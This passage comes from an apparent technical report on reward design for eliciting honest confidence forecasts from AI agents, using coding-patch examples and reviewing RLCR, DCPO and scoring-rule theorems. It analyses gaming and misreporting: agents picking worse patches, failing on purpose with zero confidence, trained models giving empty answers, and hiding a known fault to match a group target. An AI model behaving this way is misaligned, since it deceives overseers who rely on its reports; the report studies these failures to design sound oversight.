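Between these, the developer can choose which misreports lower the agent's expected reward most by choosing where f rises fastest. Suppose the overseer only needs to know whether a patch has an expectation above 0.6, because it fully reviews anything below that. The developer could give the agent one share and offer it exactly one more at a price of 0.6. The agent buys if its expectation is above 0.6, so the overseer learns only whether it is. Under Armstrong's reward, a misreport of 0.1 lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.01 anywhere on the scale.

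### When the agent learns more before it reports

All of this assumes that the agent has the same information when it chooses an action as when it makes its report. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the expert submits the recommendation and the forecast together. A coding agent might instead write a patch, test it, and then state its confidence, which gives it a reason to choose patches it can learn about through testing.

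Suppose the agent can submit patch A at once, or spend half of its time limit on tests that reveal with certainty whether the patch will pass. Testing leaves less time for repairs, so it lowers the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.6. An agent rewarded with u alone would skip the tests. Under 2qu − q², an agent that skips them reports 0.7 and earns 0.49 on average. An agent that runs them can report 1 for a patch that will pass and 0 for one that won't, so it earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.60. The agent would therefore run the tests to learn the result in advance, even though doing so lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points.

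Armstrong expected that combining the two rewards, as he had suggested, would cause a version of this effect, and he hoped it would not be large. The effect is a drawback in some settings, though an overseer may also welcome an agent that investigates its own work.

Developers can limit the effect by requiring the report before the extra tests, so the slower route earns only 0.6² = 0.36. They can also give the agent a fixed number of shares, k, on top of those it buys, which makes the reward ku + 2qu − q². Skipping the tests then earns 0.7k + 0.49 and running them earns 0.6k + 0.60, so the agent skips them if k is above 1.1. Increasing k gives the goal more weight relative to the forecast without changing which report is best.

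### Success minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use a more familiar-looking reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They give a language model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared error of its stated confidence. In the notation of the patches, the reward is u − (q − u)².

For tasks that the agent either passes or fails, this is Armstrong's formula. If u can only be 0 or 1, then u² = u, and

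u − (q − u)² = u − q² + 2qu − u² = 2qu − q².

Damani and colleagues raise the concern that a model might knowingly give wrong answers because they are easy to forecast, but they prove that it has no reason to. For any answer, the model earns the most by reporting its true chance of being right, and among honestly reported answers, it earns the most from the one most likely to be right. If we treat the reward as a sale of shares, this is because the bonus for success exactly offsets the short position that the squared-error penalty would otherwise create.

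The equivalence breaks down for graded outcomes. If a patch can pass some of its tests, u² is smaller than u for every intermediate result, and the reward becomes

u − (q − u)² = 2qu − q² + u(1 − u).

The extra term is zero for a patch that passes all or none of its tests and largest, at 0.25, for one that passes half. An honest agent now earns Q(a) − Var(u), which is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 for patch A and 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 for patch C. The agent therefore submits patch C, the worse patch. This fault is hard to notice because the agent still reports honestly, giving the overseer accurate forecasts of patches that are not the best available.

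Giving the squared error less weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.4, the agent earns 0.616 from patch A and 0.60 from patch C, so it correctly chooses patch A. But if patch A's chance of success were 0.61, the agent would earn only about 0.51 from it and would choose patch C again. For any weight above zero, the agent will prefer a safe patch to some gamble with a slightly higher expectation.

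An overseer might prefer safe patches. A bank could reasonably choose a patch certain to score 60% over one with a 30% risk of total failure. The developer should then build that preference into u, for example by giving less credit for the last few tests than for the first few, and use 2qu − q² with the new score. If the developer relies on the forecasting penalty instead, the agent's caution will depend on a weight that developers are likely to set for other reasons.

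The developer can also keep the familiar form of the reward by scoring the patch on a single hidden test. After the agent submits its patch and its report, the developer picks the test at random and sets c to 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. A patch that passes 60% of the hidden tests then has a 60% chance of c = 1. Because c is always 0 or 1, the reward c − (q − c)² equals 2qc − q². Its average over the random pick is 2qu − q², where u is the fraction of hidden tests the patch passes. This gives the agent the right incentives for a graded task, but makes the training signal noisier.

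### How much weight the forecast can bear

Developers who care about calibration may be tempted to weight it more heavily. For a pass/fail task, let λ be the weight on the squared error, so that the reward is u − λ(q − u)². An honest agent whose chance of success is Q earns

Q − λQ(1 − Q).

The best report is Q for every λ above zero, so a developer who checked only the reports would find nothing wrong with a large weight. The action is another matter. A blank patch with a report of 0 always earns 0. An attempt earns less than that if Q < λQ(1 − Q), which for λ above 1 happens whenever

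0 < Q < (λ − 1)/λ.

Below this cut-off, the agent does better to fail on purpose and say so. The cut-offs are original calculations from the formula.

| Weight λ | Reward for an honest report on patch A | Chance of success below which certain failure pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.595 | none |
| 1 | 0.49 | none |
| 2 | 0.28 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.14 | 75% |
| 10 | −1.40 | 90% |

At a weight of 4, the agent would rather submit a blank patch than patch A, even though patch A works 70% of the time. With a weight of λ, the agent starts with 1 − λ shares and buys more from there. At λ = 4 it starts with −3 shares, so it profits from failure unless it is confident enough of success to buy more than three.

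Researchers also write the weights as fractions that sum to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a reward that puts a weight of α on correctness and a weight of 1 − α on one minus the squared error. It shows that the best report is honest for every α below 1, though this incentive does not guarantee a perfectly calibrated model. For the reward to always favor the best action as well, α must be at least 1/2, because λ in the formula above corresponds to (1 − α)/α. If three quarters of the weight is on calibration (α = 0.25), λ is 3 and the agent prefers certain failure to any attempt with a chance of success below two thirds.

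Damani and colleagues state the condition for any scoring rule. Suppose the agent receives a bonus k for success and pays a penalty S(q, c), where c is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If S is a proper scoring rule, better answers never earn less if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ k for every p between 0 and 1.

The left side is how much larger the penalty is for an agent that reported p if it succeeds than if it fails. At low p this is positive, because the agent reported that success was unlikely. If the difference exceeded the bonus, the agent would be better off failing once it had reported p. For squared error the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. Only the ratio of bonus to penalty matters, so this is the same as the limit λ = 1. The condition is also Oesterheld and Conitzer's ban on short positions, since k − S(p, 1) + S(p,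 0) is the number of shares the agent holds.

A weight of exactly 1 satisfies the condition but has a practical weakness. An agent that reports 0 then holds no shares, so it earns 0 whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose that early in training the agent almost always fails at some kind of bug and learns to report 0 for it. If it then writes a patch that works, it earns no more than it does for a failure, so training does not reinforce the patch until the agent also tries a higher report. Even with honest reports, improving a weak patch adds little to the expected reward. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With a weight of 0.5, the agent holds half a share even when it reports 0, so a success still earns more than a failure, and the same two improvements add 0.065 and 0.135. For hard tasks, a weight somewhat below 1 seems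 the better choice.

### Logarithmic scores

The logarithmic rule fails the condition at every finite bonus. Its penalty is −log q after a success and −log(1 − q) after a failure. When the report is honest (q = p), the success penalty minus the failure penalty is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Damani and colleagues point out that some better answer will therefore earn less than a worse one, however large the bonus.

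With a bonus of 1 and natural logarithms, an honest agent earns

Q + Q log Q + (1 − Q) log(1 − Q).

This is 0 at Q = 0, falls below 0, and does not return to 0 until Q is about 0.65. An agent that can guarantee failure would therefore choose to fail over any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success (also an original calculation). Patch A is just above the cut-off and earns about 0.09. A pass/fail patch with a 60% chance of success would earn about −0.07, less than the 0 earned by a blank patch.

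A larger bonus shrinks the problem quickly. With a bonus of 5, the cut-off drops to about 2%, which may not matter if the agent usually has a reasonable chance of success. It would still matter for problems such as open questions in mathematics, where an attempt can be well worth making even with a 1% chance of success.

Developers may prefer to limit the penalty itself. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes training language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This caps the penalty for a single forecast at about 6.9, but the score is no longer proper. Suppose a patch has a 0.0005 chance of failing. If it fails, an honest agent and one that reported certain success receive the same capped penalty. If it passes, only the honest agent is penalized, so the agent does better by claiming certainty. The distortion is small, affecting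 only reports within about 0.3 percentage points of 0 or 1, but an overseer would rely on those reports when skipping a review. With the cap, a finite bonus is enough to keep the agent trying, but it has to be about 6.9. Squared error requires a bonus of only 1, needs no cap, and remains strictly proper over the whole range.

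## Experiments that train language models to answer and state their confidence

Damani and colleagues trained language models with their reward of success minus squared error, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They compared it with the usual way of training a model to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of any confidence the model states.

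### How RLCR works and how well it did

The model responds to each question with its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets u to 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The model earns u − (q − u)², plus a reward for following the format. In theory, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct and honestly reporting its confidence. The proof would fail if the squared error were replaced with the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

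The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), here has the model respond to each question 32 times. It then makes the responses that earned more reward than the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Damani and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the relevant ones, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

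To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence. For each bin, they calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
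|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (before mathematics) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Right-or-wrong training left the models worse calibrated on new tasks than they had been before it. RLCR roughly halved the resulting calibration error, to 0.21, but that is still too large for an overseer to trust a reported confidence of 0.9.

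RLCR's effect on accuracy is less clear. Damani and colleagues claimed no loss of accuracy in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but in their May 2026 revision they claim only that accuracy stays strong. The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so a gap of 0.9 points could easily arise by chance. For two other models, accuracy on HotpotQA was also within a point of that from right-or-wrong training. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

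A model could achieve much of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA by reporting the same confidence for every question. RLCR lowered the average squared error from 0.37 to 0.21. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 0.621 would have an average squared error of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235, and a calibration error of zero. The RLCR-trained model does slightly better because its confidence reports partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% after right-or-wrong training.

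A model can even have a low calibration error by accident. The right-or-wrong model's stated confidence was between 85% and 100% on every dataset. This made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the methods answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Skipping the analysis raised the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

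Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that should, in theory, make failure attractive. When they trained a model on squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When the reward was success minus squared error, the model was right 34.4% of the time. When the logarithmic score replaced squared error, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. Under that reward, an attempt is worthwhile only with at least a 65% chance of success, and most of the model's honest guesses would have had far less.

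On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic reward did not learn to fail on purpose, possibly because it would have had to discover that strategy itself, whereas the toy prompt offered the invalid answer. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error 0.07, both slightly worse than with squared error. Training reinforces only what the model tries, so a flaw in the reward can go unnoticed until a model that is more capable or trained for longer finds it. For the same reason, a reward with the right optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it.

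### Forecasting events that happen only once

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) argue that reinforcement learning degrades calibration in practice, although a proper scoring rule should improve it. The earlier work they cite for this used rewards for correct answers or human approval, which don't score confidence, so it agrees with the results of Damani and colleagues. Squared error also failed in their own experiment, in which they trained a model to state, during an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. The model outputs only this forecast, and each game gives a single result to score it against.

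They give two reasons for the failure. First, a single result is a noisy target, so the reward pulls the model towards whichever outcome occurred. Second, if the model reasons in words before it gives a number, training on the number also changes the reasoning, which becomes incoherent.

Patch A passes every test with probability 0.7, so a report of 0.7 is honest and a report of 0.8 is exaggerated. If the patch passes, the exaggerated report has 0.05 less squared error than the honest one. If the patch fails, the exaggerated report has 0.15 more. The honest report's squared error is 0.01 lower on average, but the exaggerated report scores better in 70% of trials. Because of this noise, a developer would need over 300 patches to distinguish the average advantage clearly from chance.

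Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of such noise. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. In one condition, he rewarded a small model for giving the exact answer. In another, he replaced the answer with 100 or 0 according to a weighted coin flip, as if an event with that probability had or hadn't happened. He ran the noisy condition twice with different coin flips. One run did nearly as well as training on the exact answers, and the other did little better than training that rewarded only the format.

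The obvious remedy is a less noisy target. Singh, Reddy and Chopra scored each forecast against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also avoided training the reasoning, either by having the model state a probability without reasoning first or by applying the reward only to the final number. A seven-billion-parameter model that forecast without reasoning first became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general model that had not been trained on the task. But its average squared error was the same as that of the general model and of a simple table of past results. The market was slightly more accurate, which the researchers attribute to live-game information that the others lacked.

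Levy used prices from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, as a stand-in for the true probabilities. After training on the site's 512 busiest questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, did. Levy used market prices for both training and testing, so the result shows that the small model learned to imitate the market, but not that it would forecast the events themselves better.

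Other results suggest that training on single outcomes can work. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-32B with proper scoring rules once real events had resolved, which reduced its squared error by 27% and halved its calibration error. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions about past events, with safeguards to keep learning stable. Averaging the forecasts from seven training runs gave a squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. It seems that developers can overcome the noise in single outcomes with enough questions and a suitable algorithm.

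The algorithm matters because GRPO, in its usual form, divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 has the lower penalty by 0.12. If it doesn't, 0.6 has the lower penalty by 0.28. Without the division, these advantages cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28, so training doesn't push the forecasts away from 0.7. After the division, the better forecast receives +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap. The higher forecast then receives +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of +0.4, and training pushes the reports up towards 1.

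In this example, which is this report's own calculation, the division turns squared error into something like absolute error, which also rewards reporting 1 for any event more likely than not. Damani and colleagues left the division out, following the 2025 forecasting work. Levy's description of GRPO includes it, so some of the harm he attributes to noise may come from the algorithm. The distortion should be smaller when each response in a group has its own answer and result, because the group then contains both successes and failures, all with the same divisor.

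Many real outcomes arrive weeks or months after the forecast, which delays feedback. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that scoring forecasts by their outcomes can also reward a lucky guess and punish a well-supported forecast. It describes recent work that instead grades the forecaster's research against a written list of criteria, which gives quicker feedback. Unlike squared error, this grading doesn't guarantee that the model scores best by reporting what it expects. If the criteria favor cautious-sounding forecasts, the model scores best by sounding cautious, whatever it expects.

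### Separate training signals for the answer and the confidence

Not training the reasoning on the reward for confidence solved one of the problems in the football experiment. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to questions with checkable answers. In its method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. DCPO trains the reasoning and answer with a reward for correctness, and the confidence with a separate reward.

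They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and tested it on mathematics and programming. MATH-500 is the easiest of these tests, AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. Each cell below gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105 | 90.2%, 0.051 | 90.2%, 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 41.6%, 0.188 |
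| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0%, 0.393 | 26.7%, 0.231 | 31.4%, 0.223 |

RLCR lost accuracy on the hard tests but not on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the seven-point drop there is about two problems, but accuracy also fell on programming. This pattern fits a known weakness of equal weighting, which is that a better answer to a hard problem adds little to the expected reward.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses to a question are also more often right. Training can lower its average confidence by making the confident responses rarer, but this makes correct answers rarer too. They prove that in such a case the two training signals point in partly opposite directions. However, the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, when it actually falls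 as the confident responses become rarer. The proof also concerns average confidence on a question, whereas RLCR scores the confidence of each answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

The evidence from Damani and colleagues is less favorable to separation. They took a model that had finished right-or-wrong training and applied a squared-error reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but compared with 0.03 for RLCR, this model's calibration error was 0.08. Its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 53% of the time. Much like the agent that reports 0.7 on every task, the model was reasonably calibrated, but its confidence gave almost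 no information about which answers to trust.

The cause may be the model from which confidence training starts. Ma and colleagues found that right-or-wrong training raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and left very little variation. If all 32 sampled reports lie between 0.95 and 1, no report of 0.6 is scored, so the algorithm cannot reinforce one. DCPO trains the answer and the confidence together from the start, before the reports have narrowed. Damani and colleagues likewise suspect that reduced variety in the already trained model made it a poor starting point.

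*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), shows that training focused on confidence can also succeed. Training with a reward based on the logarithmic score made calibration much better, including on tasks not used in training. Damani and colleagues credit an earlier version of the paper with showing that a model can keep its accuracy if the calibration reward applies only to the analysis and the confidence.

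Confidence reports can also cluster after calibration training. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed their model's reports toward 0 and 1, while Damani and colleagues found many reports between 0.4 and 0.8 on HotpotQA. The models and tasks differed, so it is unclear which result is more typical. An overseer who sees only values near 0 and 1 can tell promising patches from hopeless ones but can't use those values to decide which promising patches deserve an hour of review.

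DCPO reduces noise by using the share of correct answers among all the responses to a question. It scores each report against a blend of that share and the individual answer's result. Removing the individual result raised the calibration error from 0.128 to 0.209, while removing the group share lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%.

The group share has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the agent itself expects. Suppose the agent writes ten patches for a bug and seven work, but it has noticed that one of the other three fails on leap years. If the developer scores the report on that patch against the group's success rate of 0.7, the agent scores best by reporting 0.7 and not mentioning the fault. The target in the football experiment has the same drawback. A forecaster who knew that a team's best player had just been injured would lose reward by using that knowledge, because the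 table of past games doesn't include it.

DCPO's reward for confidence is also not a proper scoring rule, because it uses absolute error. If the group is right 70% of the time and the target weights group accuracy and the individual result equally, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The best report is 0.85 for any answer that is more likely right than wrong, whether its chance of being right is 55% or 95%. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives calibrated reports under a strictly proper rule, so their theorem does not apply to the reward they used. The evidence for DCPO's good calibration is experimental and limited to the models and tests they used. A developer could keep the separate signals but score each report by its squared distance from the individual result. This would add noise, but the reward would favor honest reports.

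### Agents that predict their own success

A coding agent takes many actions before anyone can check its work, so it can be wrong about more things than a model that gives a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents badly misjudged whether they had completed a task. In the worst case, agents based on Google's Gemini predicted success 77% of the time after finishing their work, but succeeded only 22% of the time. An overseer who relied on those predictions instead of reviewing the work would accept mostly failed work. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the best calibration, though they remained overconfident.

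Agents can still have useful information about which of their attempts failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined long research tasks, in which an agent searches for information and then writes an answer. Across 15 combinations of model and test, the agent's stated confidence at the last step ranked a success above a failure about 85% of the time on average. An agent can rank its attempts this well and be severely overconfident. For example, an agent that reports 0.95 when it succeeds and 0.8 when it fails ranks its attempts perfectly but misleads anyone who reads the numbers as probabilities. An overseer could correct those numbers by comparing past reports with results, if future tasks resemble past ones.

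The same signals could not predict failure early in a task. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first may be only weakly related to how the task ends. This limits what an overseer can save by asking for a forecast, because forecasts become informative only after the agent has spent the time and money.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training target for these longer tasks. At every step, the agent states a confidence alongside its action, and this confidence is trained to match the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything so far. Researchers had often asked whether the current step was correct, but many tasks have several valid routes, so a single step may have no correct answer to compare with. For example, a patch's early edits may look wrong by themselves and still lead to a working program.

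When an agent reports its confidence many times during an attempt that has only one outcome, a good score can be misleading. If attempts that reach their 30th step usually succeed, an agent can score well by reporting high confidence late in a task, without judging its own work. It can also score well by recognising which tasks are easy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and the number of steps taken. For a coding agent, a fair test would compare several attempts at the same bug after the same number of steps and check whether the agent reported lower confidence in those that later failed.

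### Calibrated reports and the model's beliefs

These experiments show that training can make a model's stated confidence match its results much more closely, at least on tasks like those used in training. They do not show whether this confidence comes from an estimate the model already had.

For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers, based on another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to read the right-or-wrong model's solutions and predict which were correct. On mathematics, the better classifier matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. A separate model that reads the solutions can evidently produce confidence reports as good as the model's own.

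RLCR did better than the classifiers on new tasks, though after mathematics training its calibration error was only slightly lower than the best classifier's, at 0.25 compared with 0.27. Damani and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Reasoning about uncertainty may help, the confidence reports must keep adapting as the model improves, and a model that produces both the answer and the confidence may be able to draw on its internal representations of the problem. The coding agent would need that kind of access to report its leap-year fault.

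They also tested whether the written analysis contained information that a reader could not get from the solution. They trained some classifiers on RLCR's output with the stated confidence removed, and others on the right-or-wrong model's solutions, which included no analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, but at seven billion parameters the two kinds did about equally well. The larger classifier could apparently infer from the solution what the smaller ones needed the analysis for. A report that draws only on the visible solution may therefore be accurate without revealing information that only the model has.

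In RLCR, the model also states its confidence after its answer, so the stated number cannot have influenced the answer. An earlier internal estimate might have influenced both the answer and the number, but these experiments measured only how well the stated confidence matched the results.

The reports have some of the consistency one would expect of beliefs. When the researchers kept an answer fixed and had the model repeat its analysis, its confidence usually changed little. They also had the model answer the same question repeatedly and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Since only one answer can be correct, the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, so the model was giving high confidence to answers that contradict each other. Each report might still be honest, because separate runs can arrive at different beliefs,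 but an overseer who reads only one report cannot tell how much the next would differ.

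## Asking about anything other than the goal

An overseer may want to ask a side question, one about something the hidden tests don't measure, such as whether a patch will slow the program down. Let z be 1 if the program becomes slower and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious approach is to have the agent also report a probability r that z = 1, and to subtract λ(r − z)² from its reward, where the developer chooses the weight λ.

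Suppose patch A slows the program with probability 0.5 and patch C never does. Honesty is still the cheapest report for either patch, 0.5 for patch A and 0 for patch C, but it costs 0.25λ on average for patch A and nothing for patch C. If the rest of its reward is u, the agent expects

0.7 − 0.25λ from patch A and 0.6 from patch C,

so it switches to patch C once λ exceeds 0.4. The overseer then receives a perfectly honest forecast about the worse patch.

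Oesterheld and Conitzer give a starker example with m possible outcomes. An expert recommends an action and reports a probability for each outcome. The client pays the expert according to the Brier score, a version of squared error. This is twice the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. One action is certain to lead to a bad outcome, and an honest expert earns 2 − 1 = 1 for recommending it. The best action makes all m outcomes equally likely, and an honest expert earns 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m for recommending it. With ten outcomes, the expert earns ten times as much for recommending the bad action as for recommending the best one.

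The client in this example pays only for accuracy, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no mixture of rewards would solve the problem.

### The theorem and its premises

Their theorem concerns rewards under which the agent does best by choosing the best action and reporting honestly, whatever it believes. Under any such reward, the agent expects to get exactly as much from an honest report as from a false one that implies the same expected goal reward. With such a reward, the developer can leave the agent free to be honest about the slowdown, but can't give it an incentive to be. The same is true of the variance of u, so no such reward can get the agent to distinguish patch A from a repair that always passes 70% of the tests.

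The proof first shows that two actions with the same expected goal reward must earn an honest agent the same amount. Suppose the agent earned slightly more from the repair that always passes 70% than from patch A. Then it would also earn more from a repair that always passes very slightly less than 70%, and would choose this worse repair over patch A. To make this rigorous, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare each action with a lottery between the best and worst possible outcomes, whose odds they can adjust by as little as they like. They show that the agent's reward for honesty changes smoothly with those odds.

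The second step shows that the false report earns as much as an honest one. Suppose the agent submits a patch that slows the program with probability 0.5 but reports 0.25. That report would be honest for a blend that submits this patch half the time and otherwise submits a patch with the same expected goal reward that never slows the program. Let V be what an honest agent earns at that level of goal reward. Reporting 0.25 on the blend earns V, which is the average of what the same report earns on each patch. The report can't earn more than V on either patch, because an honest report earns V there and no misreport beats honesty. Since the two amounts average V, the report must earn exactly V on each.

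Each premise excludes a narrow case that the overseer can use. The two reports must agree on expected goal reward, because the developer can penalize a misreport of Q(a). That expectation must also lie strictly between the worst and best possible values. If the agent is certain of a perfect result, a forecasting bonus cannot lead it to give up a better action, because there is none. The false report must give some probability to everything that could really happen, because the developer can impose an enormous penalty whenever something occurs that the agent called impossible. An honest agent never incurs this penalty, but an evasive one can also avoid it by calling everything possible.

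The theorem restricts nothing when a task has only two outcomes, pass and fail, because the expectation then determines the whole distribution. With more than two outcomes, any two with the same goal reward must earn the agent the same score, except in degenerate cases, so the score can't depend on the slowdown unless u does.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one exception, an expert who compares goal rewards first and uses a forecasting score only to break ties. Such an expert could have a strict incentive to forecast everything honestly. Ordinary training adds all rewards into a single number, so a developer can only approximate a tie-breaker by making λ very small.

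### The cost of a small weight

Suppose the developer asks k yes-or-no side questions and subtracts λ times the squared error on each from u. The agent could always choose the best action and answer 0.5 to every question. Each answer would then cost exactly λ/4 whatever happened, so the agent would earn Q* − kλ/4 on average, where Q* is the highest expected goal reward available. An agent that maximizes its reward earns at least this much. Since the penalties can only lower its reward, the expected goal reward of the action it takes satisfies

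Q(a) ≥ Q* − kλ/4.

Ten questions with a weight of 0.01 each therefore reduce expected goal reward by at most 0.025. The bound and the other patch figures here are original calculations. Patch A and patch C are a worst case, since the slowdown is a coin flip for one and certain not to happen for the other. The gap of 0.1 between them equals λ/4 at λ = 0.4, where the agent switches. If a developer knew that the best patch always beat the next by at least 0.1, any weight below 0.4 on a single question would do no harm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only rewards that work for every possible belief.

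The argument also works for the logarithmic score, where answering 0.5 loses about 0.69λ per question, so the bound becomes 0.69kλ. It doesn't carry over directly if the developer replaces u with 2qu − q² to elicit Q(a) as well. An honest agent then earns Q(a)², which hardly changes when Q(a) is near zero. Suppose the best patch available has an expectation of only 0.1 and a 50% chance of slowing the program. The agent earns 0.01 for submitting it, so a side question with a weight just above 0.04 gives a blank patch the higher expected reward, and the overseer loses 0.1 instead of 0.01. Using u + 2qu − q² restores the original bound, because any drop in Q(a) then lowers the agent's expected reward by at least as much.

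### Whether a small weight still teaches the report

For an agent that maximizes its expected reward exactly, any λ above zero is enough. A trained agent needs an incentive large enough to have an effect in training. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, use a measure of this incentive, which they corrected in an erratum. A scoring rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed report an agent might give without thinking, there is some belief under which honesty would earn at least c more. With squared error, the safest thoughtless report is 0.5, which loses the most, λ/4, when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. So the incentive for each report equals the largest loss of goal reward that the question can cause, and a developer who reduces either one also reduces the other.

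A small incentive is also hard to detect. Suppose the agent submits patch A and sometimes reports 0.7 for the slowdown instead of the honest 0.5. The misreport lowers the reward by 0.04λ on average, which is 0.0016 when λ is 0.04, while u is 0 or 1 depending on whether the patch works. Someone who saw only the total rewards would need over a million patches, half with each report, to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. At λ = 0.4, about 13,000 would be enough. Training can update the agent without settling each comparison, but the same noise affects those updates.

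Competing incentives are a more serious problem. If something else in training adds b × r to the agent's reward, the best report shifts by b/(2λ). A bias of b = 0.004 towards high answers moves the report by only 0.002 at λ = 1, but by 0.05 at λ = 0.04.

The developer can get more from a small weight by concentrating it where the answer affects a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care which decision the client makes. If the client knows how much an expert cares, it can add a payment that makes the expert's total reward a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, it generally can't guarantee honesty, but it can limit the damage from misreports. The limits are much tighter if the total reward curves strongly near the probabilities at which the client would change its decision.

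An overseer may need to know only whether the chance of a slowdown is above 20%. The developer could penalize the agent by 0.8w if it answers "below" and the program slows down, and by 0.2w if it answers "above" and the program doesn't. The agent then does best to answer "above" exactly when its probability is over 0.2, and the question reduces goal reward by at most 0.16w. Capping this reduction at 0.01 for both methods makes the comparison fair, and gives w = 0.0625 here and λ = 0.04 for squared error. An agent that believes 0.3 but claims to be below the threshold loses 0.00625 under the simple penalty, compared with about 0.0004 under squared error. The incentive is about 16 times as strong, but the overseer doesn't learn the exact probability.

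### Questions the developer can ask safely

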